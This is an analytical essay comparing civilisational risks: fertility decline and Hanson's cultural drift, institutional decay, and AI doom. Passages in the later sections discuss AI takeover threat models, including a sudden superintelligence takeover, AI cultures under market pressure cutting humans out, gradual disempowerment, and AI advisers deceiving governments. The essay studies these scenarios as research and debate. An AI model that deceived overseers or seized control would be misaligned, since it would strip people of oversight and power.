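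| Change in the norms themselves | Slow, because people tried to live as their parents had | Fast, because activists and youth movements set out to change norms |

According to Hanson, few people notice the loss of cultural variety because they still enjoy different foods, clothes and holidays, which have little effect on who survives or has children. He thinks educated people everywhere have become much the same in how they approach marriage, schooling and careers. His interviewer objected that religious and conservative people still have more children than others. Hanson answered that even ten distinct cultures would be far fewer than hundreds of thousands.

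Deliberate change could help if reformers aimed to make their society last. Hanson thinks they respond to other cues, so their changes are close to random in their effect on its survival.

Hanson's main evidence is that about half a dozen cultural trends now reduce fertility, including longer schooling, later marriage and more intensive parenting. He himself found it puzzling that they all lower it. Random drift should push some norms towards larger families, so a common cause such as wealth, contraception or better careers for women may be a simpler explanation. Hanson could reply that most random changes to a well-adjusted system do harm. But that would explain why so many countries moved in the same direction only if they had become one culture, which is the point in dispute.

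### Birth rates and the arithmetic of decline

Rich countries now average about 1.4 children per woman. If the replacement rate is 2.1, each generation is two thirds the size of the one before (1.4 ÷ 2.1), and after three generations the size falls to about 30% of the original (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔). The table shows each later generation's size as a share of the first, assuming 30 years per generation.

| Children per woman | After 3 generations (90 years) | After 5 (150 years) | After 10 (300 years) |
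|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 63% | 46% | 21% |
| 1.4 | 30% | 13% | 1.7% |
| 1.0 | 11% | 2.4% | 0.06% |

Total population falls later than these figures suggest, because the larger, older generations are still alive.

World fertility is 2.3 births per woman, still above 1.4, according to IISD, a policy institute that summarised the United Nations' 2024 projections. It was 3.3 in 1990, and more than half of all countries are now below 2.1. In the central projection, population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and is still 10.2 billion in 2100. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

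Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (August 2026) concluded in *Terra Incognita* that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility for the first time. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the United Nations projects. They don't insist on the exact year in which fertility fell below replacement. According to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, the gap is only a few hundredths of a child per woman, less than the possible error in the data, and they suspect that official figures overstate births in some African countries.

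Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick also found that most of the fall has come from poor and middle-income countries, and from women with less money and schooling. This is hard to explain with a theory about elites unless elite norms have spread to people without elite schooling or careers. Hanson would probably say they have. The finding also makes it harder to treat low fertility as a rich-country problem that migration can solve.

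### What Hanson expects to follow

In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson forecasts a decline that begins in about 40 years and lasts several centuries.

1. Population peaks and falls, and the world economy shrinks with it.
2. Innovation slows almost to nothing.
3. Liberal norms weaken. Hanson thinks other countries adopted them largely because the most successful societies were liberal, and without innovation there would be less success to imitate.
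4. Insular groups with many children inherit what is left. His examples are the Amish and the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews.
5. Those groups eventually grow rich, trade and travel more, merge into a new global culture, and start to decline themselves.

His model for this is the Roman Empire, where he says Christians doubled in number every 20 years for three centuries. The Amish have kept up a similar pace for over a century and now number about 400,000. If they continue, while everyone else peaks at ten billion in 30 years and then has 1.4 children per woman, the two groups would be equal in size in about 220 years, at nearly 800 million each. If the Amish doubled only every 40 years, it would take about 340 years.

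Hanson thinks falling birth rates are unlikely to end in extinction. *Declining fertility rates* (2023) quotes his calculation that ten billion people with a birth rate of 1.4 would take 1,660 years to die out. (He treats 2.0 as replacement and uses 25-year generations; with replacement at 2.1, it would take about 1,400 years.) He expects high-fertility groups to take over long before then. At a 2024 conference he called the whole scenario "not existential", though "pretty bad".

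Hanson told his interviewer that avoiding extinction comes first for him too, but that he thinks extinction risks are smaller than worried people believe. His case for attending to drift therefore depends on drift being likely and neglected, not on it having higher stakes than AI doom. He could argue from the stakes only if the losses were permanent, but he forecasts that civilisation will rise again.

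### Concern about depopulation without the theory

In *After the Spike* (2025), Geruso and Spears argue that having more people in the world can make each person better off, because more people discover more things and everyone can use what they learn. Unlike a loaf of bread, an idea can be shared without the giver losing it. They object to treating low birth rates as a matter of national interest, since the biggest benefits of a large population also reach people in other countries.

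Spears told the podcast Clearer Thinking that global depopulation means each generation is smaller than the last. That arithmetic is the same whatever the reason for the low birth rate, so someone who rejects everything Hanson says about elites and peasants could still expect fewer people and fewer ideas.

The two cases lead to different policies, however. If low fertility is the problem, raising fertility solves it. Hanson sees low fertility as a symptom of cultural drift, so a culture whose births recovered could still drift into some other harmful norm. His claim is also harder to prove, because it requires the theory of drift to be true as well as the economics.

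### Whether fewer people would end innovation

In *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate*, Hanson assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to economic activity. An economy that shrank to 40% of its peak would then produce at most 40% as many new ideas a year. He supports this with a model by Charles Jones, the economist who later estimated what AI safety is worth. In the model, N is population, A is the level of technology, and a, b and c are constants:

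world output = Aᵃ × N

yearly increase in A is proportional to Nᵇ × Aᶜ

When N falls exponentially, the growth rate of A falls towards zero as well, and consumption per person levels off.

A reader objected that this means innovation slows, not that it stops. Innovation would continue every year, but Hanson is right that the total is limited. Suppose technology improves by 1.5% a year when population peaks, and that this growth rate falls in proportion to a population that halves every 60 years. Growth is 0.75% after 60 years and 0.375% after 120. Even if this continues forever, technology never exceeds about 3.7 times its level at the peak. If output per person rises in step, people end up nearly four times as rich as when the decline began.

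That is stagnation at a high standard of living, which is much less severe than the fall of Rome. Hanson's case for collapse also depends on his claim that a smaller economy can no longer afford factories and systems with high fixed costs, so it loses abilities it used to have. This is plausible for the most complex products, such as advanced computer chips, but he doesn't estimate how small the economy would have to become. At 1.4 children per woman, the world would still have billions of people a century after its population peaked.

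*How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* contains Hanson's estimate of how much progress is left. If an economy doubles every D years before its peak and halves every H years after it, the whole period of decline produces as much innovation as

D × log₂(1 + H/D)

further years of normal growth. With D at 23.9 years and H at 60, that is about 43 years. Adding the 30 years he expects before the peak gives 73 years' worth. The answer is 58 if the economy halves every 30 years and 92 if it halves every 120. If population peaks in the 2080s, as the United Nations expects, each of these figures rises by about 30 years.

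In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson's interviewer calls the link between population and innovation the weakest part of the argument. He thinks the history of invention is too patchy for population to be the main thing to track, and notes that steam engines first became profitable in Britain, which had relatively few people. Jones himself wrote that his results "are not a forecast". The interviewer also quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading scholars of cultural evolution. Boyd thinks modern scientific institutions depend less on population size than village invention did, and that adding people brings diminishing returns. He would worry more if humanity were down to 100,000. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

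Economists know more about growth than Boyd does, but their data come almost entirely from a growing world. Only a small share of people do research today, so a shrinking population could have a larger share do it. Doubling that share would offset about 50 years of decline at 1.4 children per woman. Better tools would also offset the decline if they raised output per researcher by about 1.4% a year, which would keep total research output steady. Keeping technology growing at its present pace could take more, since people usually find the easiest ideas first.

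### Adaptive for whom

Hanson calls a culture adaptive if it lasts and spreads, whether or not it is kind, free or truthful. A society that forced women to have six children each would be adaptive if it survived, but most people who worry about low birth rates would hate to live in it.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* argues that if the Amish replace liberal societies, selection is working as it should, so it is odd for Hanson to call the outcome a failure of cultural evolution. The losses he lists, such as innovation and liberality, are losses only to people who already value those things. On this view, Hanson could just say that illiberal groups are having more children and that this is bad.

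Hanson replied that this is his concern. People who liked Roman culture should have wanted to prevent its fall, and he takes an outside view to show people that their own culture is under threat. He added that the fall of a single global culture would do widespread damage. In the interview he also advises people to choose the few things they value most and combine them with habits that will last. This position is consistent, but it means giving up any claim that evolution shows which culture deserves to win. Someone who cares little for open inquiry, or would be content in an Amish village, therefore has less reason to worry.

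The heirs also probably would not stay as they are. Four hundred million Amish could not live by farming and selling furniture to a much larger industrial economy. They would need their own factories, hospitals and engineers, and some of their children would probably acquire liberal tastes along with the training. Hanson's interviewer describes a similar process in Israel, where strict communities grow quickly and some of their members become more secular. Many educated city-dwellers have grandparents from large religious families, and there is no obvious reason the process should ever stop.

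Hanson accepts that people leave strict groups, as they have always left the Amish. But he thinks they become modern and inventive because they have a big, attractive civilisation to join. Once that civilisation has shrunk, they might join only a slightly less strict group. This is a good argument about the late stages of a collapse, but during the first century or two, the larger culture would still have hundreds of millions of people or more, and a steady flow of converts would slow its decline.

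### Whether there is time to respond

The easiest reply to Hanson is that birth rates could recover within a century. People might start having larger families again once they adjust to longer careers, or governments might find policies that work. If birth rates stayed at 1.4 children per woman for one more generation and then returned to 2.1, the population would eventually settle about a third lower than if they had recovered at once. That would be a serious loss, but later generations could reverse it.

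Hanson compares people with this attitude to a ship's officers who see an iceberg and think they have plenty of time to turn. He says that many past cultures saw low fertility as a problem, but almost none fixed it once it had gone this far. China's leaders know about the problem and have unusual power over their citizens, yet he doesn't see them acting on the necessary scale. He also thinks that if a technical solution doesn't exist when the decline starts, it probably never will.

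His own remedies show how hard the problem is.

- Governments could pay parents much more, financed by debt. Hanson thinks this would work, but expects elites to reject the effects on things they value, such as long schooling and gender equality.
- Donors could fund ten or a hundred times as many insular communities, in the hope that a few would last. Most people dislike cults, and most cults soon fail.
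- Profit-seeking firms could run governments and raise children. Hanson admits that most people hate this idea.
- His favourite is futarchy, a form of government he invented in which prediction markets guide policy. He would give it a goal that people might treat as sacred and that a declining civilisation couldn't reach, such as a million people living in space.

Hanson's interviewer came away feeling that every possible solution was blocked. For donors, this apparent lack of solutions is a bigger problem than the long time scale. Almost nobody works on cultural drift, but it is hard to name a project on which the next million dollars would make much difference. The case for more attention is stronger than the case for more funding, because research and discussion are cheap and Hanson says he mainly wants help thinking the problem through. Birth rates are easier to act on than drift, but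 large payments to parents would take a substantial share of public money and political effort.

### What delaying AI would cost

The writer James Pethokoukis calls it an amazing coincidence that smart machines are rising just as the human population starts to shrink. The timing largely determines how the two priorities compare. If machines could do the work of the researchers a smaller population would lack, innovation would no longer depend on population size, and AI systems already do some research.

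In his older posts, Hanson called human-level AI before the pause an "off chance" and warned that policies to slow AI would make that deadline harder to meet. His interviewer thought this too pessimistic given recent progress. The 2026 panel's median forecasts put very capable AI around 2050, before both projected population peaks.

On those dates, a short pause in AI development would do little demographic harm. If it delayed such AI from 2050 to 2060, the population would barely have begun to fall by then. Suppose a pause cut the chance of AI doom by one percentage point, and that a long decline would be a tenth as bad as doom. The pause would then have to raise the chance of that decline by more than ten points to do more harm than good on these grounds. A ten-year delay seems unlikely to do that. A permanent ban could, if Hanson is right about the decline, because it might remove the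 best chance of avoiding one.

Someone who counts only people alive today would care even less about this harm, since the worst of the decline would come after those people had died. But it should matter much more to anyone who thinks a lost liberal culture would never return.

People who put AI first argue that depopulation is too slow to take priority. If AI goes badly, they say, birth rates in 2150 won't matter, and if it goes well, people will have far better means of dealing with them. The second claim is weaker than the first, because more research can make raising children cheaper and old age longer, but it can't make people want larger families.

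### Who would be in control

The disagreement is also about whether AI could help with cultural drift. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson says he has become a bit more hopeful, provided that human-level AI arrives before civilisation declines. His reason is that people refuse to let markets run more of human life but seem willing to let them run AI. Competing AI systems could then develop new norms under strong selection, as peasant villages once did. He thinks people might prevent this by loving AIs so much that they protect them from competition, or by fearing them so much that they use alignment to make them share human culture.

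Many AI safety researchers would see the hoped-for outcome as the danger. AI systems that evolve their own norms under market pressure, with no duty to follow human ones, could easily end up running the economy for their own purposes. One of Hanson's readers asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures when the obvious adaptation is to cut humans out. If humans permanently lost control this way, that would by definition count as AI doom, even if the machines' civilisation flourished. Hanson is less troubled because he thinks of AIs as humanity's descendants. This disagreement is about whose future matters, so more evidence about birth rates or computer chips won't settle it.

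He also has doubts about the solution. In the interview, he says AI would learn its values from human culture and could drift in the same way. Selection among AIs would be strong, because people could copy them until their wages fell to the cost of running them. But variety might stay low, and circumstances would change even faster than they do now. He thinks aligned AI would decline along with human culture. That assumes alignment means copying today's norms, including their faults. People might instead use trustworthy AI to work out which norms were harmful, and then choose whether to change them.

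The order of priority therefore depends mostly on two beliefs.

| | People can keep control of advanced AI | People probably can't |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do most research by about 2060 | AI makes up for missing researchers, and harmful norms are a slower, separate problem | AI doom comes first, and birth rates hardly matter |
| AI can't do so until well after 2100, if ever | Birth rates and culture move up the list, and slowing AI has a real cost | Both need work, and a long pause buys safety at the price of a longer decline |

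Current forecasts favour the top row, and Todd's finding that most forecasters expected too little of AI strengthens that case. Within that row, even a modest chance of losing control is enough to put AI ahead of birth rates for anyone who thinks human control matters. Hanson's case is stronger as a reason to prepare for the bottom row, in which AI stalls and there are fewer young people each decade and no machines to replace them. A few dozen researchers studying why birth rates fall and what raises them would be useful if that happened, and their work would divert almost nothing from AI safety.

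## Failing institutions as a rival risk and as a cause of the others

Hanson worries about norms that nobody designed, while other writers worry more about designed institutions such as governments, courts, health agencies and treaties. Some of them think failing institutions can bring down a civilisation even without AI or nuclear weapons. If they are right, institutional failure competes with AI risk for attention and money. Others think weak institutions mainly make other disasters more likely and harder to survive, in which case repairing institutions is partly a way of working on AI risk.

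### Why societies fall

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp blames collapse on elites, who in his account compete for wealth and status until inequality makes a society fragile. He calls large states that rest on the threat of violence "Goliaths" and counts the United States, China and Russia among them. He said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that societies become unstable once they reach a high level of inequality and hierarchy.

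His evidence includes a database that his publisher, Penguin, says covers more than 440 societal lifespans over 5,000 years. In its review of *Goliath's Curse*, Kirkus Reviews quotes his average lifespans as 326 years for a state and 155 years for the largest states. If the risk of collapse were the same every year, an average state would have about a 26% chance of falling within a century, and one of the largest about 48%.

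But the fall of a state is much less severe than the collapse of civilisation. When the Soviet Union broke up after 69 years, its people suffered years of hardship, but fifteen states took its place. If ten large states each had Kemp's average lifespan and fell independently, the chance of all ten falling in a given decade would be about one in a trillion. A worldwide collapse would therefore require the fall of some states to cause others to fall. Kemp thinks this could happen because today's civilisation is so interconnected.

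He also found that past collapses often improved the lives of ordinary people, according to The Guardian's *The history and future of societal collapse* (2025). This complicates the case for making collapse a priority. A farmer whose emperor fell could stop paying taxes and keep farming, but most people now depend on systems they couldn't replace for food, water and electricity. The next collapse could therefore be far worse than past ones, and the historical record is a poorer guide to it.

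Kemp's critics doubt that the historical record is strong enough to support his argument. One reviewer in Book Marks' collection on *Goliath's Curse* says that Kemp admits to a lot of "educated guesswork" in the first part and that his thesis weakens later. Another finds his prescriptions too general. Peace Magazine's review (2026) notes his admission that 99.99% of the people who lived in the millennia he covers are missing from the historical record.

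Nearly all large ancient states were unequal and nearly all have fallen, so inequality would have preceded most collapses even if it had caused none of them. A comparison of equal and unequal states of similar size would be more persuasive. On the present, Tangermann quotes Kemp's view in *Expert Says Collapse of Human Civilization Looks Like the Most Likely Scenario* that "self-termination is most likely". Kemp gives no date, so nobody can compare this with a forecast for 2100.

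### How far democracy has declined

*The People's History of Collapse*, a sympathetic essay on Kemp's book, argues that democratic participation makes societies more resilient. If so, the recent shift towards autocracy is bad for resilience. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. It finds that 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. Forty-four countries are becoming more autocratic, compared with 12 in 2005, and only 18 are becoming more democratic.

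The report comes from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which draws on the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its main index runs from 0 to 1 and combines free elections with civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive. The size of the decline depends on how one averages the countries.

| How countries count | Peak of the index | Fall since the peak | Equivalent earlier level |
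|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | None in over 50 years |

A few big countries account for much of the difference. India has nearly 18% of the world's people, so its move from democracy to autocracy in V-Dem's classification explains most of the rise from 50% to 74%. The United States has a similar effect on the average weighted by size of economy. American elections have so far held up, but Nord and colleagues no longer class the country as a liberal democracy, and they estimate that Congress's power to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025 alone.

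These figures show that rulers face weaker checks, which is close to what Kemp fears, but not that governments are losing the ability to govern. China is near the bottom of the index, yet few people would doubt that its government can build a railway or lock down a city. The world was also this undemocratic in 1995 by one average and in 1978 by another, and it didn't collapse. So there is good evidence that an important kind of institution is getting worse, but nobody has a credible way to turn that evidence into a probability of collapse.

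### Risk factors

The other claim about institutions doesn't need such a probability. In *The Precipice*, Ord distinguishes risks from risk factors, which are conditions that raise the chance of several catastrophes without being catastrophes themselves. His main example is war between great powers. He guesses that about a tenth of existential risk over the next century would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not fight one another.

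Ord puts the total risk at about one in six, so a tenth of that is roughly 1.7 percentage points. This is less than his 10% for AI or his 3.3% for engineered pandemics, but 17 times his estimate for either nuclear war or climate change. He concludes that a donor or a young person choosing a career might do more good by working on great-power war than by looking for asteroids.

Ord has already counted the 1.7 points under other entries on his list, including AI, since governments at war might rush dangerous systems into use. Ranking AI above great-power war therefore compares a total with one of the risks that contribute to it.

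A broad definition can also easily make a risk factor look important. "Society doesn't take catastrophes seriously enough" could account for nearly all existential risk, but it is too vague to guide action. The same objection applies to "failing institutions". A useful risk factor has to be narrow enough for people to change, like the lack of a hotline between two nuclear powers.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

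Researchers who study earthquakes and floods have a more precise way to describe what institutions contribute. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply it to existential risk:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the external source of danger, such as an earthquake. Exposure is the extent to which people or systems are in its path, and vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do damage. The same earthquake might kill nobody in an empty desert, few people in a city with strong buildings and good rescue services, and thousands in a city without them.

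Liu and colleagues think research on existential risk concentrates too much on hazards. Their list of vulnerabilities includes the lack of effective global institutions, public distrust of authorities during a disaster, and worldwide dependence on a few staple crops. It also includes social norms that promote high fertility, whereas Hanson worries about low fertility.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters for setting priorities. Suppose that over the next century AI has a 10% chance of producing a dangerous event that could end in catastrophe, and that an engineered pandemic and a nuclear crisis each have a 5% chance. Everyone is exposed, so exposure is 1. Institutions fail to contain each event with a probability of 0.4. The summed risk is

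(10 + 5 + 5) × 0.4 = 8 percentage points.

(The chance of at least one catastrophe is slightly lower, at 7.8%, if the three are independent.)

Cutting the failure rate by a quarter, to 0.3, lowers the sum to 6 points. Halving the AI hazard, from 10% to 5%, does the same. A seemingly modest improvement in institutions lowers the sum as much as a major success in AI safety because it applies to all three dangers.

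The example overstates the value of reforming institutions because it treats them as a single thing. The inspectors who visit missile silos don't screen orders for synthetic DNA, and neither they nor the DNA screeners audit AI companies. If each danger has its own institutions, cutting the failure rate for AI alone saves 1 point, while doing the same for pandemics or for nuclear crises saves half a point. Someone who could make only one of these repairs would still start with AI. The case for general reform is strongest where one institution serves many purposes, such as a competent civil service, honest courts, or a working line of communication between Washington and Beijing.

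Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, used the same formula two days after Coxon's resignation. He argues that if someone designs a deadly virus with AI's help, the virus is the hazard, and that somebody might have designed it slightly later without AI. People who fear such a virus should therefore want stronger public health institutions and laws that make its creators liable, whatever tools they use.

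This is sensible advice, but "slightly later" could mean twenty years, which is long enough to develop better vaccines. AI could also put such a virus within reach of thousands of people instead of a few dozen. Benthall accepts that an AI that tried to dominate humanity would be a different kind of threat. To prepare for it, he wants more research on how people have resisted domination in the past, and on whether people could sabotage the supply of energy and components such a system would need.

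### Dangers that bypass institutions

The formula is least useful when the hazard is so large that nothing else matters. Liu and colleagues make an exception for such cases. Their example is a physics experiment that makes the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable, which no institution could contain. A sudden takeover by a superintelligence might be another, since it could be over before any institution responded.

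Suppose institutions always fail against a sudden takeover but still fail only 40% of the time against everything else. The table shows how the example changes as sudden takeovers make up more of the AI hazard.

| Share of the AI hazard that is sudden takeover | Summed risk (points) | Saved by cutting institutional failures by a quarter | Saved by halving the AI hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 2 |
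| Half | 11 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| All | 14 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, preventing AI disasters is worth five times as much as improving the response to disasters in general. The tie in the original example depended on assuming that institutions would get a chance to respond.

But institutions can also act before a dangerous system exists. A regulator that stops a company from training one lowers the AI hazard itself, as does a treaty that keeps two countries from racing each other. The bottom row is therefore a reason to favour institutions that prevent a danger over those that respond afterwards, such as rescue services, but not a reason to discount government action in general.

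### AI that wears institutions down

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks sudden AI takeover has received too much attention. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh calls it the decisive type of risk, in which an abrupt event causes an existential catastrophe. In the accumulative type, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

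Her illustration is set in 2035, when fake videos have made it nearly impossible to know what is true, criminals can break into ordinary household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. People no longer trust the media or the state, and automated trading has made markets unstable. None of these problems threatens civilisation by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, nobody believes official announcements, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

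In the formula's terms, AI increases vulnerability for years before it supplies the final hazard. The final hazard could also be something other than AI, since a solar storm or an ordinary war might do the same damage to a society weakened in this way. Bias, surveillance and misinformation, which critics of the doom argument want people to discuss instead, could therefore be early stages of an existential catastrophe.

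Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have often collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This is a good reason to think a collapse could spread everywhere, but not that it would be permanent, and the world did recover from Covid-19. Her scenario is clearly a global catastrophe, but whether it is existential depends on the chance of recovery. That chance is uncertain, which also makes nuclear war hard to rank.

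The two types call for different policies. For the decisive type, Kasirzadeh suggests central control, such as an international agreement like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. For the accumulative type, she suggests a network of local and regional bodies that watch for smaller harms, much as environmental agencies do. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative type is less likely, but says the case for it needs support from computer simulations.

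### Institutions that no longer need people

Kasirzadeh describes institutions breaking down, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a stranger outcome, in which institutions may work extremely well but stop serving human beings. Its argument has six claims, which can be summarised in the following steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
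2. People keep them that way partly by choice, through voting and spending, and partly because nothing would function without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
3. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Losses in one area spread to the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying against laws to protect them.
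6. In the end, people can't command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

Workers have received around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If firms no longer need workers, they no longer pay them, and people have less to spend. A state that relies on taxes from AI companies also has less reason to listen to its citizens. Because all of this can happen without any AI system rebelling, Kulveit and colleagues say that making AI systems obey their owners isn't enough. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this outcome.

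People might remain comfortable for a long time. In the milder version, their incomes rise while their share of economic power falls towards zero. In the harsher version, machines eventually outbid them for land and energy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people are permanently disempowered only if they also have no realistic way to regain their influence. Dependence alone is therefore not doom, since people already delegate many decisions to pilots, doctors and software while keeping the power to change the rules.

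Oil states offer a rough test of whether governments neglect citizens they don't need. *Position* (2026), a proposal for a tax on AI use, compares a future state funded by AI taxes to Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela, and says that most citizens of such countries live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state spends heavily on its citizens but gives them little say. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, yet Nord and colleagues place it among the three most democratic countries in the world. It was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government's income no longer depends mainly on its people's work, provided that people build them first. But even Norway still needs its citizens to run its hospitals and defend its borders, so no country has yet shown how a government treats citizens it doesn't need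 at all.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe only feedback that makes things worse. In their scenarios, society moves towards disaster with hardly any serious opposition, whereas real people form movements, go on strike, change their minds and start wars. Jedlička expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause major upheaval, possibly before the technology arrives.

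Public hostility to data centres and Sanders's bill to pause AI development are evidence for Jedlička's view. Kulveit and colleagues allow that people may notice, but argue that those who resist will lose ground to competitors who don't. The outcome may depend on timing, because a general strike is a powerful threat only while the economy needs workers. Jedlička's alternative is not very comforting either, because violent conflict over AI would increase the other collapse risks.

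### What a 70% to 80% chance of doom means

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, gives the highest estimate of doom discussed here. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he put the chance at 70% to 80% by 2100. Comparing this figure with Hubinger's 10% does not show that gradual disempowerment is seven times as likely as extinction.

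Duvenaud counts as doom any world in which almost everything he values has been lost. That includes both extinction and a world in which more competitive beings have replaced humanity, even if they are fairly interesting. He expects this because competition has always forced living things to change beyond recognition or die out. Wiblin asked how his estimate of the chance of doom would change if he thought a lively future full of such beings was good. Duvenaud said it would fall to 5% or 10%, roughly the chance he gives to a single stable power locking in the wrong values. So most of his estimate depends on a moral judgement about who should inherit the future, and Hanson could agree with his forecast without calling it doom.

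The estimate also covers more than gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future begins with people slowly losing influence, followed by either an alignment failure or a faster takeover. He describes himself as an amateur in history and economics, and says he went on the podcast partly to provoke experts into doing better. He can't conclusively rule out, for example, that people could live indefinitely on a small share of a vast machine economy.

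The future he considers most likely does show why AI risk and institutional risk are partly one problem. A government that has handed its decisions to AI advisers is less able to notice that a system is deceiving it, and a public that has lost its bargaining power can't force a company to stop. Money spent on keeping elected officials in charge of AI could be budgeted under either risk, so a debate over which should come first would be partly about labels.

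Institutional failure and AI doom are partly separate problems. The slow erosion of democracy would have little to do with a superintelligence seizing power next year, and the oligarchs Kemp describes and the autocrats V-Dem tracks would remain even if AI progress stalled.

### Resilience and its critics

If AI causes harm partly through existing weaknesses, fixing those weaknesses is one defence against it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that resilience is the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks and must become central. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They disagree both with those who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and with those who want to protect existing institutions from change.

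In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Their best example is computer security. When the first internet worms spread, teenagers could bring down major websites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their software automatically and getting better at fixing it, and nobody restricted access to computers. To guard against biological attacks, they recommend closer checks on orders for synthetic DNA and on dangerous materials.

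Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks this is not enough. He believes governments may have to stop companies from selling some products, because AI systems develop dangerous abilities that even their makers don't foresee. It is hard to prepare hospitals or power grids for an attack that nobody has imagined. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that restrictions would delay attackers only briefly, because the techniques are widely known and openly available models are only months behind the best ones. A defence that relies on keeping AI away from attackers could also fail all at once if someone found a cheaper way to train models.

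Delaying attackers by a few months can be valuable if defenders use the time. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in hospital software. Hospitals need nine months to fix them, and attackers get a comparable model after three, which leaves the hospitals exposed for six months. If restrictions delay the attackers' model to month six, the exposure falls to three months. If hospitals work twice as fast instead, it falls to a month and a half. If both happen, the hospitals finish first and are never exposed. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, so the disagreement is over how much of the effort should go into restricting it.

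Another weakness of resilience is that it depends on the institutions that need repair. Kapoor and Narayanan say it is neglected partly because the American government is weak, and resilience would require it to pass laws, fund many agencies and get them to cooperate. Banning a product takes fewer people. If institutions are as rigid as Kapoor and Narayanan say, a plan that relies on better ones may be too slow for AI systems that improve every few months.

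The other weakness is vagueness. As Duvenaud told Wiblin, "No one's against better institutions, basically." Governments already spend heavily on courts, schools and health agencies, so institutions in general are not neglected, and it is hard to know what another million dollars would change. Duvenaud thinks that work on how to keep a whole civilisation serving human interests is even more underfunded than ordinary AI safety research, but much harder to make progress on. Proposals to fix the software in a particular hospital or screen a particular company's DNA orders are specific, and they deserve money under almost any view of AI. But they deal mainly with people who misuse AI, and would do little to stop a sudden takeover or to keep citizens important to a state that no longer needs their labour.

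### AI as a help to government

AI might also make institutions better at handling other dangers. Duvenaud and colleagues are training a language model only on text from before 1930. They can ask it to predict the headlines of 1940, check the answers, and then use the methods that worked to forecast the 2030s with a modern model. If this succeeds, officials could forecast a policy's likely effects before adopting it. Kapoor and Narayanan want schools, hospitals and power companies to use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

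Liu and colleagues point out that AI surveillance could help catch someone engineering a pandemic, but could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents. The surveillance might also reveal where a country hides its nuclear weapons, which could tempt a rival to strike first.

In the earlier example, the pandemic and the nuclear crisis contribute 4 points of risk between them without AI, and AI adds another 4. If AI halved the failure rate for those two dangers, it would remove only 2 points, so the world would still be more dangerous than without AI. If better institutions also halved the failure rate for AI itself, the total would fall to 4 points, the same as if nobody had built AI. To make the world safer on balance, AI would have to improve institutions by more than that, and sudden takeovers would have to be rare.

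## Who should set the order of priorities

Better institutions would still need someone to tell them which danger to work on first. Most of the people who put AI doom at the top of the list build AI, study it or fund research on it. Some critics say they profit from the alarm, and others say their values are too unusual for them to choose on everyone's behalf. Asking the public is the obvious alternative, but people's answers depend heavily on what they are asked.

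### Whether the warnings are a sales pitch

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour charges that warnings of AI doom serve the industry's profits. He calls them "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Saying that AI could end humanity makes it sound worth enormous investment, and the danger gives each company a reason to keep building, since less careful rivals might otherwise build it first. Ball thinks the industry has trained journalists to assume that the people who make AI must know best. He was dismayed that so few journalists asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from.

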